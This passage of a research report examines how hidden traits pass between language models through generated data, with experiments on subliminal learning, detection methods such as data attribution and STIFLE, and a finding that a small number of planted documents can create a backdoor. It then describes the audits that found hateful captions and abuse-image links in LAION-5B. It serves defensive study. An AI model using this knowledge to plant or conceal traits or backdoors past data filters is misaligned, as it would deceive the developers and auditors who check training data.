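| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require a shared start. But it is far weaker without one, and the medians overstate the typical gain because they exclude students that didn't exceed the controls. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) reports transfer across model families despite data-level defences.

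Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These sequences retained 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect. A check of word or number frequencies might therefore detect the signal in one generator's output but miss it in another's.

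### Looking for the trait in the training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's behaviour, whatever the example appears to be about. One simple version compares two gradients, which describe how the weights would change if the model trained on a particular text:

score = cos(gradient for the training example, gradient for an answer naming the animal).

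A high score means that learning from the example should also make the answer more likely. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tests three such methods on three models, with three animals for each.

The most consistent method worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of examples was enough to produce the full effect, and students trained on a small set of the lowest-scoring examples chose dogs less often than the untrained model did. The method separated examples much less clearly for elephants. With OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole examples was nearly useless except for dogs. The team found no consistent explanation for these differences.

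Scoring individual tokens worked better than scoring whole examples, probably because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens scattered over many examples. Even with token scoring, the attribution methods mostly did worse than a search for divergence tokens, which are the points where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. That search requires several teachers with known preferences, which a developer with one borrowed generator wouldn't have. Attribution also requires the developer to name the suspected trait, because the calculation starts from an answer that shows it.

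Egan and colleagues, in October 2026, reported a way to find a trait without naming it. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. Skills should change by different amounts from task to task, while the teacher's trait should leave a similar mark every time. The method averages the changes in weights, then reduces the directions that vary most:

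*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄/‖*S*⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Here Δ̄ is the average change, *S* measures how the changes vary across datasets, and *û* is the estimated direction of the trait.

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait's direction and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a skill's. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, but the variance is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimated direction points almost entirely along the trait's.

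The developer can then exaggerate the model's movement along this direction and read its output. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and seven new tasks, models altered this way mentioned the hidden animal even in answers about other subjects. Egan and colleagues report that removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

The method provably works if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill, isn't needed for the tasks and varies independently of the skills. The calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. A generator's habit of writing long introductions would also be consistent across tasks and might hide a subtler preference. The experiments covered animal preferences in models that shared a base, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a political bias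 or with a student model built on a different base.

### Testing the generator and a student

A trait that can't be seen in generated text can still be obvious in the model that generated it. Vo and colleagues' teacher models mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about animals, but the data that passed the filter contained only digits and punctuation. Developers should therefore test a generator's behaviour before using its text. These tests can miss a trait if they don't include the right questions. In Lamerton and Roger's study, auditors failed to expose the models' secret loyalty to a politician when they didn't know the politician's name.

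Developers should also record the generator's base model and any models that wrote its training data. The risk of transfer is highest when the generator and the student share a base model. In that case, the developer may be able to choose an unrelated generator. The earlier models matter because a trait can survive several rounds of training. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers generated by the previous model. Students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after one round and 21.1% after ten. The untrained model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Two of the three starting teachers were chosen because much of their data passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

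A developer can use test students to find effects that nobody sees in the text. The borrowed generator and a trusted model each rewrite the same 10,000 pages. The developer then fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each set and compares the two students on a wide range of questions. The test should be most sensitive when the students are copies of the generator's own base model, if it is available, because traits usually transfer most strongly between models that share a base. A difference between those students would show that the text can carry a trait. The developer would then repeat the test with the model that will be trained on the text.

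The questions need to cover more than the suspected trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how a teacher's preference for one colour, animal or city changed a student's preferences for 30 such options. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's probability rose more for another option than for the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

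The developer should also vary the system prompt, because a student that doesn't show a trait under one prompt may still have acquired it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. The team then added one student's shift to the untrained model, which began to mention owls even without a system prompt.

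### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The number and paraphrase experiments fine-tuned an existing model on text from a single teacher. Pretraining usually starts from new random weights, so the model doesn't share a starting point with a borrowed generator. It also mixes generated text with text from many other sources. Both differences should weaken the effect, though these experiments don't show by how much.

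Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer also depends on the stage of pretraining. They used Pythia models from different stages as teachers and students. Transfer through numbers was weak at early stages and rose sharply later, and early students generally learned less than later ones from the same late-stage teacher. Generated text may therefore pose more risk in midtraining than at the start of pretraining, particularly if a company uses one version of a model to write data for the next.

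The effect of dilution is harder to predict. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents created a backdoor even when more clean text was added, but those documents taught the model to respond to a rare trigger phrase, and ordinary text would seldom contradict that response. Everything else the corpus contained about animals could weaken a general preference for dolphins.

Researchers could measure this by pretraining models at DCLM's smallest scale with 1%, 5%, 25% or 100% of the text paraphrased by a generator with a preference for dolphins. Control models would train on paraphrases of the same documents by a neutral version of the generator. With three seeds, this would take 24 runs, or about 620 chip-hours. Generating up to 8.2 billion tokens with each version of the generator would be a much larger job. The researchers would compare the probabilities the models assign to animal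 names, since models this small may not answer questions reliably.

Developers would then repeat the experiment by continuing to train the generator's own base model on the same mixtures. If the preference appeared only in models built on that base model, developers could avoid most of the risk by using an unrelated generator. If it also appeared in models trained from scratch, changing generators would not be enough, and developers would need to test students on the proportions of generated text they planned to use.

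## Are the developer's own checks enough? The audits of LAION-5B

Developers usually choose, run and report the tests of their own auxiliary data models, so the public rarely learns what those tests missed. LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, is an exception. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released it in 2022, explained how it had filtered the data, and let anyone examine the result. Outside researchers later found hateful captions and links to suspected child sexual abuse material that LAION's published tests had not revealed.

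### How LAION chose and tagged the images

LAION-5B consists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they searched Common Crawl for images with alt-text, a description that websites can supply for people who can't see the image. They then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into embeddings, to measure how well each caption matched its image. If *u* is the image's embedding and *v* is the caption's, the score is their cosine similarity:

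*s* = (*u* · *v*)/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖).

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion candidates.

A second model gave each remaining image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be pornographic or sexualised. The team kept the high-scoring images so that researchers could study them, and published the scores so that users could remove those images. It also used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal images, but its description of that step gives no error rate. The team warned that harmful images would probably get through and advised against using the dataset in finished products.

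### Which classifier produced the tags?

Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier image classifier recognised 96.45% of the unsafe images in a hand-checked test and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The team replaced that classifier with a small network that works from CLIP embeddings, so these figures are not the error rates of the published tags.

Beaumont (2022) confirms in the dataset's announcement, also called *LAION-5B*, that the published scores came from the CLIP-based detector. The detector was 96.1% accurate on a balanced test of 3,000 hand-labelled images. Schuhmann (2022) states in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* that people had not checked all the labels on the detector's training examples.

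The share of tagged images also rules out the earlier classifier as the source of the tags. Only about 3% of the images in LAION-5B scored above 0.5, the threshold for counting as unsafe. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe images would have tagged about that share of the dataset even if every image were safe.

The detector's accuracy still matters to other developers, because some have reused the detector. NVIDIA's documentation shows that its data-preparation software, NeMo Curator, downloads the same model from LAION.

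### From a few thousand test images to billions

If 3% of the 5.85 billion images were unsafe, there would be about 176 million of them. The earlier classifier, which missed 3.55% of unsafe images in its test, would have left about 6.2 million of them untagged. It would also have tagged about 452 million safe images.

The tags would therefore have been much less reliable than the test suggested. Three-fifths of the test images were unsafe, so about 95% of the images the classifier flagged were unsafe. In a dataset with only 3% unsafe images, the figure would have been about 27%.

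It is harder to estimate the errors of the detector that LAION actually used, because the announcement gives only its accuracy. If half the test images were unsafe, an accuracy of 96.1% means that the miss rate, *m*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, add up to 7.8%. If the detector made errors at the same rates in the full dataset and tagged a share *t* of it, the true unsafe share is

(*t* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

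The table shows three possibilities for *t* = 3%.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | True unsafe share | Unsafe images left untagged | Safe images tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 14.8 million | None |
| 1% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 8.6 million | 57 million |
| 2% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 3.7 million | 116 million |

All three rows fit the published accuracy, but the number of missed images varies by a factor of four across them. LAION could have narrowed the range by publishing the two error rates separately. Even then, the figures would have covered only sexual images, because the test measured nothing else.

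### Hateful captions beside acceptable images

The detector scored only the images, so Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined the captions. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs, and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. They used pysentimiento, an open-source language classifier, to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted a person or group, or was aggressive.

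At least one of these probabilities exceeded 0.5 for 0.298% of the captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. The sampling error was much smaller than this difference. At the second rate, all 2.32 billion English pairs would include about 8 million such captions. The team suggests that the rate may have risen because LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, or because it drew on worse parts of Common Crawl.

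Removing the images tagged as unsafe left many probably hateful captions in place. Among images that the detector scored at 0.5 or higher, 6.25% had such captions, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But about 97% of the English-language images scored below 0.5, so by these rates more than half of the probably hateful captions accompanied images that the detector had passed. The team also read samples and found extremely abusive captions about women beside inoffensive images. A more accurate image detector would not have caught these, because the abuse was in the captions.

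The count of 8 million depends on how pysentimiento classifies captions. The team acknowledges that it knows of no research on how well the classifier handles different varieties of English or particular subjects. The classifier gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to one caption, a partisan headline about taxes and illegal immigrants that some readers would call political opinion. The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable than the total, because the same classifier scored both.

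*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested models trained on the two datasets. With the larger dataset, the tendency to match photographs of Black men with the label "criminal" rose fivefold. The accuracy of LAION's smallest model on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also rose, from 62.9% to 65.7%. A developer who compared the datasets by that benchmark would have chosen the larger one without noticing the change in bias. The experiment doesn't show that hateful captions caused the change, since the datasets differed in size and many other respects.

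### The search for illegal images

David Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory began studying LAION-5B in about September 2023. Thiel says in the Tech Policy Press interview *Exposing the rotten reality of AI training data* that an outside party had noticed suspicious content and could not get anyone to act.

According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, most American institutions, including Thiel's team, may not legally view child sexual abuse material to verify it. The researchers instead used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike a checksum, this fingerprint is designed to stay similar when someone resizes or re-saves the image.

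The researchers submitted links for matching without viewing abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

Thiel (2023) published the results in December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material, about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset. A random test set of 3,000 images would have had about a one in 2,000 chance of including one. LAION would have needed to sample about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

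Hash matching can find such rare material, but only images that an expert organisation has already recorded, so it can't show that a dataset contains no others. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that the researchers had examined only a small part of the material and expected more discoveries.

### Withdrawal and repair

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) objects that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication. It argues that auditors should tell an organisation first, so that the organisation can remove the material sooner.

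To help LAION repair the dataset, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian centre supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already hashed the dataset's images in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had replaced the image behind a link. By comparing the two sets of hashes, it could find suspected illegal images without opening any links.

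| Source of the hashes | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Total removed | 2,236 |

The total is smaller than the sum of the rows, presumably because some links matched more than one list. The total includes the 1,008 links that Thiel had identified. The Internet Watch Foundation's list alone would have found fewer than 1% of the matches, so a developer who checked only that list could have wrongly concluded that the dataset was almost clean.

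LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer work. That is reasonable for the exact files on the lists, but the count doesn't cover unknown images. It also doesn't cover altered copies of known images, because LAION matched ordinary hashes, which change when a file is altered.

LAION reports that the safety detector scored the overwhelming majority of the matched images above 0.99, although its account is inconsistent about whether any scored below 0.95. For these images, the main fault was therefore how LAION used the scores, not the detector's accuracy. LAION had published the scores and left removal to users, and a high score did not keep an image out of the dataset.

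In August 2024, LAION released two versions of a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. One excludes about 65 million pairs that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text. The safer version excludes all pairs with a score above 0.45, about 176 million in total. Because LAION removed so many pairs, someone with an old copy can delete every pair missing from the new version without learning which links matched the lists.

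### What the outsiders had that LAION's test lacked

Birhane and colleagues asked a different question. LAION had tested only whether its detector recognised sexual images, although it already held the captions and could have run a text classifier on them. A second image detector would have had the same limitation, as would the three that Aubin and colleagues combined for their own dataset.

Thiel had reference data that LAION had not used. Microsoft's service let him check images against fingerprints (hashes) of known images, and the Canadian centre could confirm matches that his team could not lawfully view. LAION has since recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web get hash lists from such organisations, because current filters alone are not reliable enough.

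Both audits also depended on the links, captions and scores that LAION had published. LAION's openness had already led to better tagging for LAION-5B, which Schuhmann and colleagues introduced after outsiders criticised LAION-400M in 2021. An organisation that had published nothing would have avoided the criticism, but its dataset might have contained the same links.

### Auditing the documents a filter excludes

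LAION did not save its raw data, so nobody can examine the 44 billion or so pairs that it rejected. In *Who's in and who's out*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of filter using CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion pairs from a testbed called DataComp. DataComp's developers published the pairs before applying CLIP, so the researchers could compare what the filter kept with what it rejected.

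The researchers took a version with 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of those with English captions passed this filter. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, which implies that only about 20% of the other pairs passed. CLIP had learned from English captions, so its scores for captions in other languages probably depend partly on the language as well as on how closely the caption matches the image.

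The filter also changed which people appeared in the images. In 11,000 images that each contained one face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A second method, based on CLIP's own embeddings, found a similar but smaller gap, with 28% of male faces and 25% of female faces passing the filter.

The filter did not always favour the largest group. Images that the second method grouped as Black passed most often, and those it grouped as Asian passed least often. Captions containing words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

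These groups come from software guesses or keyword matches, and the images differed in more than the people they showed. For example, some websites may write better alt-text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Scoring each image against paired captions that differ only in an identity term would help isolate that term's effect.

The audit did not cover pairs that DataComp's safety filters had removed before its developers published CommonPool. But the researchers found that those filters had missed large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites. They also point out that developers had made CLIP a standard filter for data that trained widely used image generators, even though OpenAI's documentation for CLIP ruled out any deployed use.

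### How much access should outsiders have?

Publishing a corpus gives outsiders the most freedom to choose their questions, but the Stanford Cyber Policy Center notes that an open dataset is difficult to clean or stop distributing when no central authority holds the data. Publication also raises privacy concerns. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of them but removed every match as a precaution.

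Rejected documents are often even more sensitive. Publishing the scores is also risky, because attackers could use them to learn what passes a filter, and people could use high unsafe scores to find harmful images.

The resources required also limit who can carry out an audit. Birhane and colleagues needed 6.2 terabytes of storage to download the English part of LAION-5B, and they did not have the resources to analyse all the images. They argue that assembling such a dataset takes fewer resources than examining and cleaning it, and call for computing power to be set aside for independent auditors. They also encourage companies to audit themselves, but consider the results less credible than those of an independent audit.

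A developer could reduce these risks by letting auditors work inside its own systems. The auditors would bring their questions, classifiers and hash lists, and take away only counts and approved examples. To make it harder for the developer to substitute better documents, the audit could follow these steps:

1. The developer gives the auditors a hash of its complete score log, including the rejected documents.
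2. The auditors choose entries at random from the log.
3. The developer produces the documents, and the auditors compare their hashes with those in the log.
4. The auditors rerun the filter on the documents and check the recorded decisions.

If the developer had falsified 1% of the entries, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The audit could not detect documents that the developer had never logged. To check illegal images, the auditors would have to rely on hashes and on organisations authorised to handle such material.

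Without this kind of access to the training data, outsiders have to take the developer's word for how it was filtered. Axios reports that Stability AI, which trained image generators on LAION data, said it had filtered the data first. Nobody can test that claim without knowing which images remained. Schuhmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that the companies behind many leading image models had not released their training data. Outsiders therefore could not audit those models' data as Thiel audited LAION-5B.

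The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. Neither law gives outside researchers a right to search a corpus, see its scores or read the documents a filter rejected.
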